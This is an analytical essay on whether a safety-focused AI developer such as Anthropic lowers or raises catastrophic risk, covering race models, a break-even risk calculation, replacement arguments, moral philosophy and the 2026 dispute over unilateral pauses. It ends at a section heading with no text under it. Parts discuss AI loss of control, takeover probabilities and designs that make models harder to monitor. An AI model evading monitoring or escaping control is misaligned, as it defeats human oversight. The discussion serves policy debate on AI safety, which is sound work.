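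Suppose a company believes there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful. Let *A* be what the company gets if both are careful, *B* if it alone is careful, *C* if it alone cuts corners, and *D* if both do. Being careful is the better choice when *p*(*A* − *C*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*D* − *B*). High trust means a large *p*. Shared upside raises *A*, because both gain from responsible development, and low exposure raises *B*, because a company loses little by being careful alone. Low advantage reduces *C*, the reward for exploiting a careful rival, and shared downside reduces *D*. If *C* is larger than *A* and *D* is larger than *B*, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, so more trust will not help.

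A safety lab could improve several of these terms. If it earns good money while testing its models thoroughly, it shows other companies that they can afford to be careful alone. If it publishes convincing evidence of danger, they should expect to lose more from a race in which everyone neglects safety. But if the lab takes its rivals' customers, they also lose more by falling behind, which can lower *B* again after the lab's example has raised it.

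Falling behind also seems to make people take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to continue with unsafe development after both players had chosen it. These were individuals in a simplified game, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and safety staff to restrain them. Even so, the result is awkward for a strategy of leading by example, because a safety lab that takes the lead puts its competitors behind.

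*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents the most optimistic two-player model. Most of the researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races has a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI if it wins. Pausing removes that risk but makes winning less likely.

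The game can end in four ways. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion" the leading state pauses and the trailing state takes the opportunity to race.

The outcome depends largely on how bad each state thinks it would be to lose control of the AI, compared with how good it would be to win safely. Suppose the two states are level in the race, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about who will win. According to the formulas, both states race if a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a Trust game, and above that both pause. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

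For companies, this suggests that a careful example can matter a great deal in the Trust range and very little outside it. Below that range rivals ignore the example, and above it they would pause anyway. In the Subversion case, a careful leader's restraint gives the follower an opening. But Roussel and colleagues' model has no third player and treats the risk of racing as fixed, so no player can become safer by copying another. They expect that extra players would leave less room for a pause. Researchers also disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they would lose too much by coming second.

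Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the middle range in more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium they find when the danger is low, and it is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high. In between, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, so a safety lab can help by speeding up safety research even if no one imitates its conduct. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

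A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds a similar middle range for trust. In its model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they could either stop immediately or race until disaster. A lab known for meaning what it says could therefore help, but only if its rivals are already close to trusting it.

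### When rivals copy practices

If rivals do copy a safety practice, they may use part of the benefit to go faster. Gan tests a case in which all labs' safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs didn't speed up, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less risky, they put 61 percent of their computing into capability research instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, the extra speed cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk. Copying still lowers the risk in Gan's model, but by less than a list of adopted practices would suggest.

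Customers can also push companies towards safety, as Amodei says. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits. The provider has a weaker incentive and may invest too little, because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Tsoy confines the model to minor errors, which customers notice and punish. Customers who pay for fewer chatbot errors have no particular reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

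Rivals may also wait to learn from someone else's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms sometimes hold back to learn from a competitor's experience. A careful lab that released first and published what went wrong would make waiting more attractive. But a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

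None of these models includes everything the two sides argue about. Gan's model includes speed and danger but fixes the effort labs spend on safety, while Tsoy's has a market for safety but no race. A much cruder calculation can at least combine acceleration, a careful lab and copying.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers here are an illustration, chosen to be easy to follow, and they estimate nothing. Suppose that without the safety lab the chance of a catastrophe is 0.20, and that only the first developer to reach some dangerous level of capability can cause it. Now add the lab. It has a one-third chance of arriving first, and its own risk if it does is 0.12. Its rivals copy some of its practices, which lowers their risk by 5 percent, from 0.20 to 0.19. The total risk is then

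⅓ × 0.12 + ⅔ × 0.19 = 0.167.

The lab also speeds up the field, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose this multiplies all the risks by 1 + *a*. The lab then lowers total risk only if *a* is less than 20 percent, the point at which 0.167 × (1 + *a*) reaches 0.20.

A sceptic could keep the method and change two inputs. Suppose the lab is only slightly more careful than its rivals, with a risk of 0.18, and they copy nothing important from it. The total is then ⅓ × 0.18 + ⅔ × 0.20 = 0.193, and a relative increase in total risk of about 3.4 percent would cancel the benefit.

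| Case | Lab arrives first | Lab's risk | Rivals' risk | Total before lost time | Break-even *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety lab | – | – | 0.20 | 0.200 | – |
| Much more careful lab, some copying | ⅓ | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.167 | 20% |
| Slightly more careful lab, no copying | ⅓ | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.193 | 3.4% |
| Some copying, lab never arrives first | 0 | – | 0.19 | 0.190 | 5.3% |

The last row isolates the effect of the race to the top. In the favourable case the lab lowers risk by 3.3 percentage points, of which 2.7 come from the chance that it arrives first and only about 0.7 from rivals copying it. With these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the careful company getting there before the others, which is the argument Amodei says he is not making. For copying alone to do as much good, rivals would have to reduce their risk by about 17 percent, more than three times what the favourable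 case assumes.

The break-even point stays the same if every risk is multiplied by the same factor. If every risk in the favourable case were half as large, it would still be 20 percent. Two people can therefore agree about whether Anthropic raises or lowers total risk while disagreeing widely about how dangerous AI is, or the reverse.

Defenders and critics disagree mainly about the other inputs. Defenders think that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals and that those rivals copy things that matter. Critics doubt both claims and think the lost time is more valuable. The two sides also disagree about what the world would be like without Anthropic. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI and made that company safer, the starting risk might have been 0.18 instead of 0.20, and the favourable case would then break even at 8 percent.

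A lab's chance of arriving first is also hard to separate from the amount of time lost, since the same competitive models that give it a chance of winning make its rivals hurry. A defender of the argument who assumes both a high chance of winning and very little acceleration is probably making incompatible assumptions.

Using the break-even point requires converting lost months into extra risk, and Gan's model offers a rough way to do this. At racing speed, arriving one month later removes about 6 percent of the total risk, whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 or 25 percent. At that rate, the break-even point is a little over three lost months in the favourable case and between two and three weeks in the sceptical case. Gan's months all fall in the late period when AI is doing much of the research, so a month lost in 2023 may have added much less risk. The rate also depends on Gan's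 guesses about how quickly safety research produces results. But if one competitor can plausibly shorten that late period by a few months, the favourable case is much closer to break-even than the 20 percent figure suggests.

The assumption that only the first developer matters also helps the lab's case, because each time the lab wins it replaces a more dangerous winner. If instead every developer who reaches the dangerous level adds a separate risk, two rivals with a risk of about 0.106 each would produce the same starting total of 0.20. A newcomer half as dangerous as either of them would raise the total to 0.24, even if it did not speed anyone up. The rivals would have to cut their own risks by nearly a quarter to cancel this increase. Under this assumption, the lab can lower total risk only if its good example makes its rivals safer, and a 5 percent improvement is not enough.

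The better assumption depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the first very powerful system could stop later ones from doing harm, or would itself do the irreversible harm, the arrival of that first system matters most. If the danger is that someone steals or misuses a model, or that any one of several companies loses control of its own, each additional developer adds to the risk.

### Published judgements of the net effect

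A few people have put numbers on their overall judgement. One estimate, from the online forums where people debate AI risk, scores an average AI lab at −100 per dollar and Anthropic at −75. Both sides can cite it, because it rates Anthropic as less harmful than the average lab but still harmful.

The implications of such an estimate depend on where the dollar would otherwise have gone. Giving it to Anthropic improves matters by 25 if it would have gone to an average lab, but makes them worse by 75 if it would have stayed out of AI. The two effects cancel out if three-quarters of Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to other labs. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's investors would have funded another AI developer, so the score is not enough to determine whether Anthropic does more harm than good. The score also has no natural unit, and it is hard to see what observation would change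 Anthropic's from −75 to −50 or −110.

Another judgement, given without a number, comes from a comment on the LessWrong post *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The commenter reports turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because they did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was good for safety, and doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. That round valued the company at $1 billion, and by the time of the comment Anthropic was planning one at $170 billion. Giving up that much money is good evidence that the commenter was sincere, but it does little to show whether the judgement was correct.

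More people have estimated the overall danger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, relates it to the lead time available for safety work in a 2025 post about what he calls Plans A, B, C and D. Gan cites his estimate of a 75 percent risk when developers make almost no safety effort. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. These figures describe different events over different periods, so they cannot simply be averaged.

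Greenblatt's approach is the most useful of these for the dispute over Anthropic because it makes risk depend on a company's lead, which can be gained or lost. A careful leader can use its lead to work on safety, and an extra competitor close behind shortens that lead, much as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But if the extra competitor is the careful one, it may be the company that gets to use the lead. These are one researcher's judgements about events that have never happened, and nobody has checked comparable judgements against results.

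An estimate of Anthropic's net effect is weaker still, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20 percent with Anthropic and 21 percent without it claims to know the gap to within a point, though respected estimates of the total risk range from 5 to 75 percent. Such forecasts would be easier to test if people published separate estimates of how much more careful Anthropic is, how much its rivals copy it, how likely it is to build advanced AI first, and by how many months it speeds up the race. Evidence about one input, such as a rival adopting a safety test, could then change that estimate without changing the others.

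## What abstaining would give up

Any estimate of Anthropic's effect depends on a guess about what would happen without it. The company's defenders argue that if a careful developer stayed out, others would build powerful AI anyway, and the developer's investors, chips and staff would go to companies that worry less about safety. The companies that build AI also set the norms for building it, so a developer that stayed out would have no say in them. If the defenders are right, abstaining would give up influence and barely delay powerful AI.

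Someone can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. OpenAI and Google would certainly have kept building AI without Anthropic, but they might not have taken up all the resources that Anthropic uses. Developers might still have learned safety practices from people who don't build AI.

### How much of the gap others would fill

If a lab abstains, its rivals may replace all of its work or only part of it. Suppose three equal labs do all the work at the frontier, and the field needs 24 months at its present speed to reach some dangerous level of capability. One lab closes, and the other two take over a share *r* of its money, chips and staff. If speed is proportional to resources, the field now moves at (2 + *r*)/3 of its old speed. If the others take over everything, the field's speed doesn't change. If they take over three-quarters, the field needs about 26 months, a delay of about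 two months. If they take over only a quarter, it needs 32 months, a delay of eight.

Research usually has diminishing returns, so the real delays would be shorter. But the figures can be compared with the rough break-even points of about three lost months for a much more careful lab and two to three weeks for a slightly more careful one. On that comparison, the much more careful lab does good by staying only if its rivals would absorb at least about two-thirds of what it left behind, and the slightly more careful lab only if they would absorb more than nine-tenths.

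Defenders often assume, without arguing for it, that other companies would almost entirely replace a lab that abstained. In a 2023 forum debate, a critic of Anthropic distrusted any argument that others would have done the same harm anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what they would have done. An extra leading company also encourages investors and shows newcomers that they can compete, and nobody can predict these effects. The critic added that only Anthropic was matching OpenAI's products at the time, so without it OpenAI could have taken longer over each release. The critic guessed that over nine months Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months.

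The critic's opponent, who favoured a successful careful lab, replied that launching a product some months early brings powerful AI forward by less than that, since research continues whether or not products are released. He also thought that OpenAI would soon feel pressure from many companies, whatever any one of them did, and Google's later recovery supports him on that point. But he conceded, in a point defenders of Anthropic seldom mention, that in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he had been much more negative about careful labs because he feared this kind of acceleration. He changed his mind only once the race had started, and even then stayed ambivalent. The replacement argument is therefore a much better reason for staying in the race in 2026 than for founding a new competitor in 2021.

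Money, chips and people are also replaceable to different extents. An early investor in Anthropic has defended himself by saying that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not. He is probably right, but this shows only that one investor can replace another in the same company. Without Anthropic, some of the money might have been invested outside AI. He admits that he hesitated because investing also signals approval. Chips are more fully replaceable, at least in the short run, because someone else would rent the ones Anthropic didn't.

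The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies can easily replace staff. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that if researchers refuse jobs in alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), a frontier company will hire someone equally good who doesn't care about catastrophe. But Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI risk, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that good AI researchers are "nearly irreplaceable" and worth tens of millions of dollars each. Both can be right, because a company with thousands of applicants can fill most posts but can't easily find another dozen leading researchers.

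Anthropic's founders belonged to the scarce group, so their decision to start a second lab probably mattered far more than any later engineer's decision to join it. Even where a boycott by worried people works, it slows a company a little but also leaves it with a staff who worry less. For someone who would do safety research, the effect on the staff is probably larger than the slowdown, which is why Halberstadt's advice is more persuasive for alignment jobs than for jobs making models more capable.

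### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Suppose other labs would fully replace one that abstained. Whether that would make it right to build is an old question in moral philosophy, and the best-known treatment is Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover thought that most people, faced with actual cases, are not inclined to take this excuse very seriously. But he found it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly or only by their consequences, since the consequences would be the same either way.

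Glover distinguished this excuse from similar ones, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that claim with a famous example. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, though no villager can notice what any one bandit took. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if that fraction is imperceptible.

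By the same reasoning, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few days can't dismiss those days as too few to matter. But the bean example doesn't count against a company if its rivals would have caused the same speedup without it.

Bernard Williams had described a closer case two years earlier. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job helping to develop them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with greater zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, should tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this was right, because it ignores people's special responsibility for what they themselves do. George's position is very like that of a worried researcher with an offer from an AI company. It is less like that of Anthropic's founders, who opened a new laboratory rather than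 filling an existing post.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This gives people who care about consequences a way to object to the excuse that others would do the harm anyway. If two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither can plead that the other's shot would have killed the victim. The leading AI companies could avert the danger if they all stopped, so on this view none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is less clear how the principle applies to someone who joins a harmful group to reduce the harm it does, as Anthropic says it is doing.

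So even if rivals would fully replace a careful company that abstained, that would show at most that the company does no extra harm by building. To have a reason to build, it must also show that it makes things better, by being safer itself or by changing how its rivals behave.

Glover also pointed out that a refusal can influence other people. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". The argument that someone else will do it assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed, but a respected researcher who turns down a job may lead colleagues to do the same, or make the work harder to defend socially. Participation also influences others, which is why Liron Shapira complained that Anthropic makes building AI look acceptable.

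### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic once did something close to abstaining. In the summer of 2022, when it was a start-up of about 50 people, it finished training a chatbot called Claude that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Releasing it could have made the company rich and famous, but Amodei held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March.

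Amodei explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were.

Defenders of Anthropic can cite this as a case of almost complete replacement. Anthropic gave up its chance to be first, OpenAI took that chance within about five months, and the race began anyway. Anthropic then had to catch up with OpenAI in customers and attention, and OpenAI decided what a public chatbot would be like.

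Critics can use the same episode to show that Anthropic once believed releasing a powerful model speeds up rivals. If that was a good reason to wait in 2022, it is hard to see why it should count for so little now that models are much more dangerous. The delay also did not ruin the company, which has since become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

Knowing what happened inside OpenAI would help settle this, but outsiders have only rumours. People on the forums have said that OpenAI employees learned what the unreleased Claude could do. One poster put the probability at only about 30 percent that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. If so, Anthropic had already set off the race by building the model, and holding it back achieved little. But nobody has produced a document or a witness to support the claim.

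Even without the rumour, the case is weaker evidence than either side would like. Anthropic delayed selling a model but kept training more capable ones. The episode is little evidence of what would have happened if the founders had never started a lab, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT sooner if Claude had come out in August.

### What a place at the frontier has bought

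Finally, defenders claim that builders set the norms. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed, and Amodei listed that endorsement among costly choices in a reply to a critic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Even CA23, who opposes Anthropic's strategy, thinks commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

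A leading developer's support probably made it harder for its rivals to claim that the new duties were unworkable. But a state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote the bill, advocacy groups sponsored it, and it drew on a report by academics the governor had convened. The year before, Anthropic had given qualified support to Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, after obtaining amendments that weakened it, and the governor still vetoed it. So a frontier company's endorsement helps but isn't decisive.

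A lab's influence over law can also do harm. In 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. It would have overridden much state AI law, and Zvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei has since written that any federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Amodei was answering, also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework to comply with SB 53, and that this framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. If that is accurate, Anthropic helped create a legal duty and then showed other companies an easy way to meet it.

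The quickest match came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI later announced it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. A company that built no AI could hardly have drawn this response, since it would have had no lab to open. But neither company has fully kept its promise. According to Zvi, both give evaluators less access than employees have, because they have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is costly and annoying.

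Other rivals took far longer. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. A model can be out of date in six months, and during those 17 months Meta kept releasing models that anyone could download. Any of these matches may have causes other than imitation, since the companies faced the same incidents, governments and journalists at the same time.

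### The quarrel over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander defended staying in the race in an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He attributes three demands to SURA's supporters. A company that takes the danger of AI seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to continue.

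Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything people would do without one. He prefers Plan A. Under Plan C, the companies that worry about alignment race to get as far ahead as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

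Alexander's case against SURA depends on his view that a global pause is unlikely, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C. That plan needs worried people in the leading companies, and it needs those companies to be ahead. If the worried people leave and the worried companies stop, the pause may still fail, and the race would then continue among companies with nobody inside to restrain them. Alexander therefore wants people to both campaign for the pause and prepare for its failure. He also thinks SURA would reduce the chance of a pause.

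In his reply, Zvi accepts more of Alexander's argument than the tone of their exchange suggests. He agrees that a pause may well not happen and that much of the hope then lies in Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone carried it out in full. But he argues that no individual decides for everyone, so even though the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, it doesn't follow that each person or group should. He expects a moderate number of resignations and public warnings to help Plan A, and probably Plan C too, by waking up the public, politicians and the staff who remain. He also disputes Alexander's claim that SURA has become the consensus among people who worry about AI, saying that even the weak version is a minority position.

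Much of this dispute is about quantities. Zvi thinks it is obvious that racing wastes valuable time and that resignations help, and he wants to argue about how much. The probability that Plan C would work matters more than either amount. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect anyone to solve the alignment problem alone with a lead of six to 12 months.

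Zvi is less sure, but he sees several ways the chance of disaster under Plan C could exceed 90 percent. Companies would hope to keep each generation of AI safe enough to help make the next one safe. That may not work even if they do it well, and from what Zvi knows of the labs, he doubts they would. Even a company that succeeded might have no good plan for using a superintelligence that obeyed it.

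The lead itself is doubtful. CA23 expects that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend on safety when the time comes, and Amodei's own estimate is that American developers are at most a few months apart. If either of them is right, a plan that needs a lead of six to 12 months would be hard to carry out. This also matters for the replacement argument, which defends Anthropic's place at the front partly by what the company would do with its lead.

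Zvi also has a moral objection. He does not see himself as someone who puts rules before results, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone is the kind of act such rules forbid. He allows that a person might do it anyway for good enough reasons, as long as they do not pretend it is something else. Alexander had compared this to paying to use frontier AI, which supports it a little. The comparison appalled Zvi, who treated it as another case of the excuse Glover discussed, which he says he rejects fully. This goes too far as an answer to Alexander, because his main point is that whoever did it instead would do it worse, which is closer to George's dilemma than to the bare excuse.

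In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies to Alexander by drawing on Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to prefer methods that work better for good people than for bad ones, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing is the second kind of method, because any group that believes it is the good side can reason its way to Plan C. He considers the plan functionally the same as the crude nationalism of technologists who want America to dominate AI.

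Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause that includes everyone or, failing that, one among the worried companies. But if bargaining fails, he wrote, nobody should press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. He votes for the Democrats although he thinks American party politics is vicious. He wouldn't ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army just because war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate it.

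Pace offered others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a state stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction in order to get ahead of a rival doing the same.

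Alexander's and Pace's comparisons differ in how the better party's participation affects everyone else. A vote for the Democrats does not threaten to destroy the country, but in Pace's examples the second stockpile is as deadly as the first. Each writer assumes his own answer to the disputed question of whether a careful company's superintelligence is much safer than a careless one's. Alexander's soldiers and voters are also already in a contest that others began, so none of his examples involves deciding whether to start a new army.

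Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander argued against the weakest version of a unilateral pause, as Alexander admits deep in his essay. Irving proposes that a leading lab announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. The lab would write its own definition of the pause, to fit its teams, and invite other companies and governments to improve it. Its staff would move to alignment and product work. If nobody followed, the lab would start training again.

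A temporary unilateral pause weakens the replacement argument considerably, because the company keeps its staff, its customers and most of its influence while it finds out whether others will respond. It loses at most roughly the length of the pause, plus the time it needs to regain momentum. That loss still matters when rivals are only a few months behind. Alexander would prefer companies to promise to pause if others do too. Irving doubts that such promises are any easier to obtain, since they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses unilaterally gives its rivals a clear action to respond to.

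### Influence without building

People who don't build models have shaped some of the norms that defenders credit to the race to the top. When Anthropic introduced its RSP, it credited ARC Evals (now METR), a small testing organisation, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Governments also had some influence on Meta's later framework. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies including Meta promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Meta published its framework in February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit, so the deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does.

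Still, outsiders needed a company willing to go first. ARC Evals had an idea for a policy, and the RSP showed that a business could adopt one and keep selling its products. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, as the partly kept promises of September 2026 show, and no British law requires a company to give an unreleased model to the government's AI Security Institute. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping labs inspect one another. Such funding lets outsiders develop the methods, but the labs must still agree to use them.

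Outside protest has been weaker. In March 2026, people marching against the AI race gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

Six months later a single resignation seems to have done more. Zvi's conference report on AI, *The Curve Bends You*, credits the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic and surrounding events with alarming the labs' employees, getting the labs to speak up and alerting the public and Washington. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that another resignation, a day of testimony in New York City and a long magazine article had followed by early October, and that OpenAI had fired three of its safety employees. This is the best evidence for the second half of SURA, that raising awareness works, but it does not separate Coxon's influence from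 that of the attack, which would have frightened people anyway.

Coxon also had an audience because he had worked at Anthropic. Halberstadt argues that a resignation, especially by several employees together, influences the public and the employer far more than a refusal to apply. He advises people to announce before they join what would make them leave. The argument gives a worried person a reason to join a frontier company, but not to stay regardless of what it does. It is also of little use to a founder, because a company that quits the race in protest cannot keep supplying insiders.

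Alexander's proposed union would let employees use that power without leaving. If OpenAI's managers ordered a design that made a model harder to monitor, saying that Anthropic would build it if they didn't, staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike against it too. He argues that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, so staff could slow research when their managers cannot. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees organise, but no such strike has happened yet. The threat would work only if the researchers who are hardest to replace took part, and SURA's supporters are asking those researchers to leave.

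## Whether setting norms requires being in the lead

Developers took up METR's idea of a safety framework only after one of them had gone first, which raises the question of how advanced the developer that goes first has to be. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reprints, Amodei writes that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he has learned this repeatedly. Calvin had complained about a blunter remark from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place", made after AI companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026.

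Amodei has since backed away from the blunt version. According to Zvi, Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the remark better. Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

The remark and the footnote support different strategies. If second place brings no influence, a safety lab has to lead or give up on having any. If influence declines gradually, the lab can accept less of it in order to speed up its rivals less. It could do safety research without training frontier models, stay just behind the frontier, build frontier models but delay releasing them, or try to lead.

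### Research without frontier models

A safety organisation that trains no frontier models adds almost no competitive pressure, since it doesn't compete for customers and rents few chips. It can still change what people know about the race. Researchers from METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This is better evidence than Anthropic's figures about itself, because METR sells no models.

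The drawback of this position is that outside groups depend on the developers. Anthropic invited the researchers in and, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Outside groups also have no product to withhold and no research jobs at a frontier company to offer, so they can't use the pressure from recruits and customers that Amodei describes.

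### Just behind the frontier

Anthropic was behind when it set its most widely copied norm. It published the RSP in September 2023, six months before Claude 3 gave it a model to rival GPT-4. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. When Anthropic reviewed the policy in 2026, it counted these frameworks among the RSP's successes, along with the laws in California and New York that now require something similar. Zvi harshly criticises the company for breaking promises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he agrees that the RSP got the two rivals to act.

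DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, when governments were asking for such documents. This weakens the claim that Anthropic caused the change, but it would do so whatever Anthropic's rank at the time, so it doesn't suggest that a leader would have done better.

Anthropic's later record at the frontier includes practices that rivals have declined to copy. Amodei lists several choices that were costly to the company. One is using filters against biological weapons that are so strict they block a good deal of legitimate biology. He says that competitors sometimes "sell against us" by advertising their more permissive models. Another is refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. He believes Anthropic was the first frontier company to do this and is still the only one.

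The practices that spread fastest were cheap for rivals to match. A company can write a safety framework, or let in evaluators on its own terms, without losing many customers. Biology filters and sales bans cost revenue every day, and a rival gains by not having them. Cost seems to be a better explanation than Anthropic's position for which practices spread, although a handful of cases is too few to rule out that both matter.

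A lab that stays behind still puts pressure on rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. A safety lab one month behind OpenAI therefore narrows OpenAI's lead as much as a careless lab would. A lab six months behind adds much less pressure, but it loses the customers who want the best model and the money they would bring in to train the next one. It also gives up the chance to be first to find a new danger and warn people about it.

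The made-up numbers of the break-even calculation can also show what leading has to achieve to be worth it. Let each lost month raise every risk by 6 percent, the rough rate in Gan's model. A lab that leads has the same one-third chance of arriving first and the same 5 percent effect on its rivals' risk, and it brings the dangerous level forward by two months. A lab that stays behind never arrives first, gets half as much copying, and brings the level forward by one week. The total risk is then:

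| | Lab's own risk is 0.12 | Lab's own risk is 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leads | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| Lab stays behind | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Doubling copying lowers the total by only about half a percentage point, while the extra acceleration adds about two points. Leading is better in the first column because a much safer company may reach the dangerous level first. If the lab is only slightly safer than its rivals, leading beats following only when it brings the dangerous level forward by less than about a month. The answer would be different if leading multiplied influence by five or ten, as "hugely" might suggest, but the record of copied practices gives little support for so large a factor.

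### Holding back Mythos

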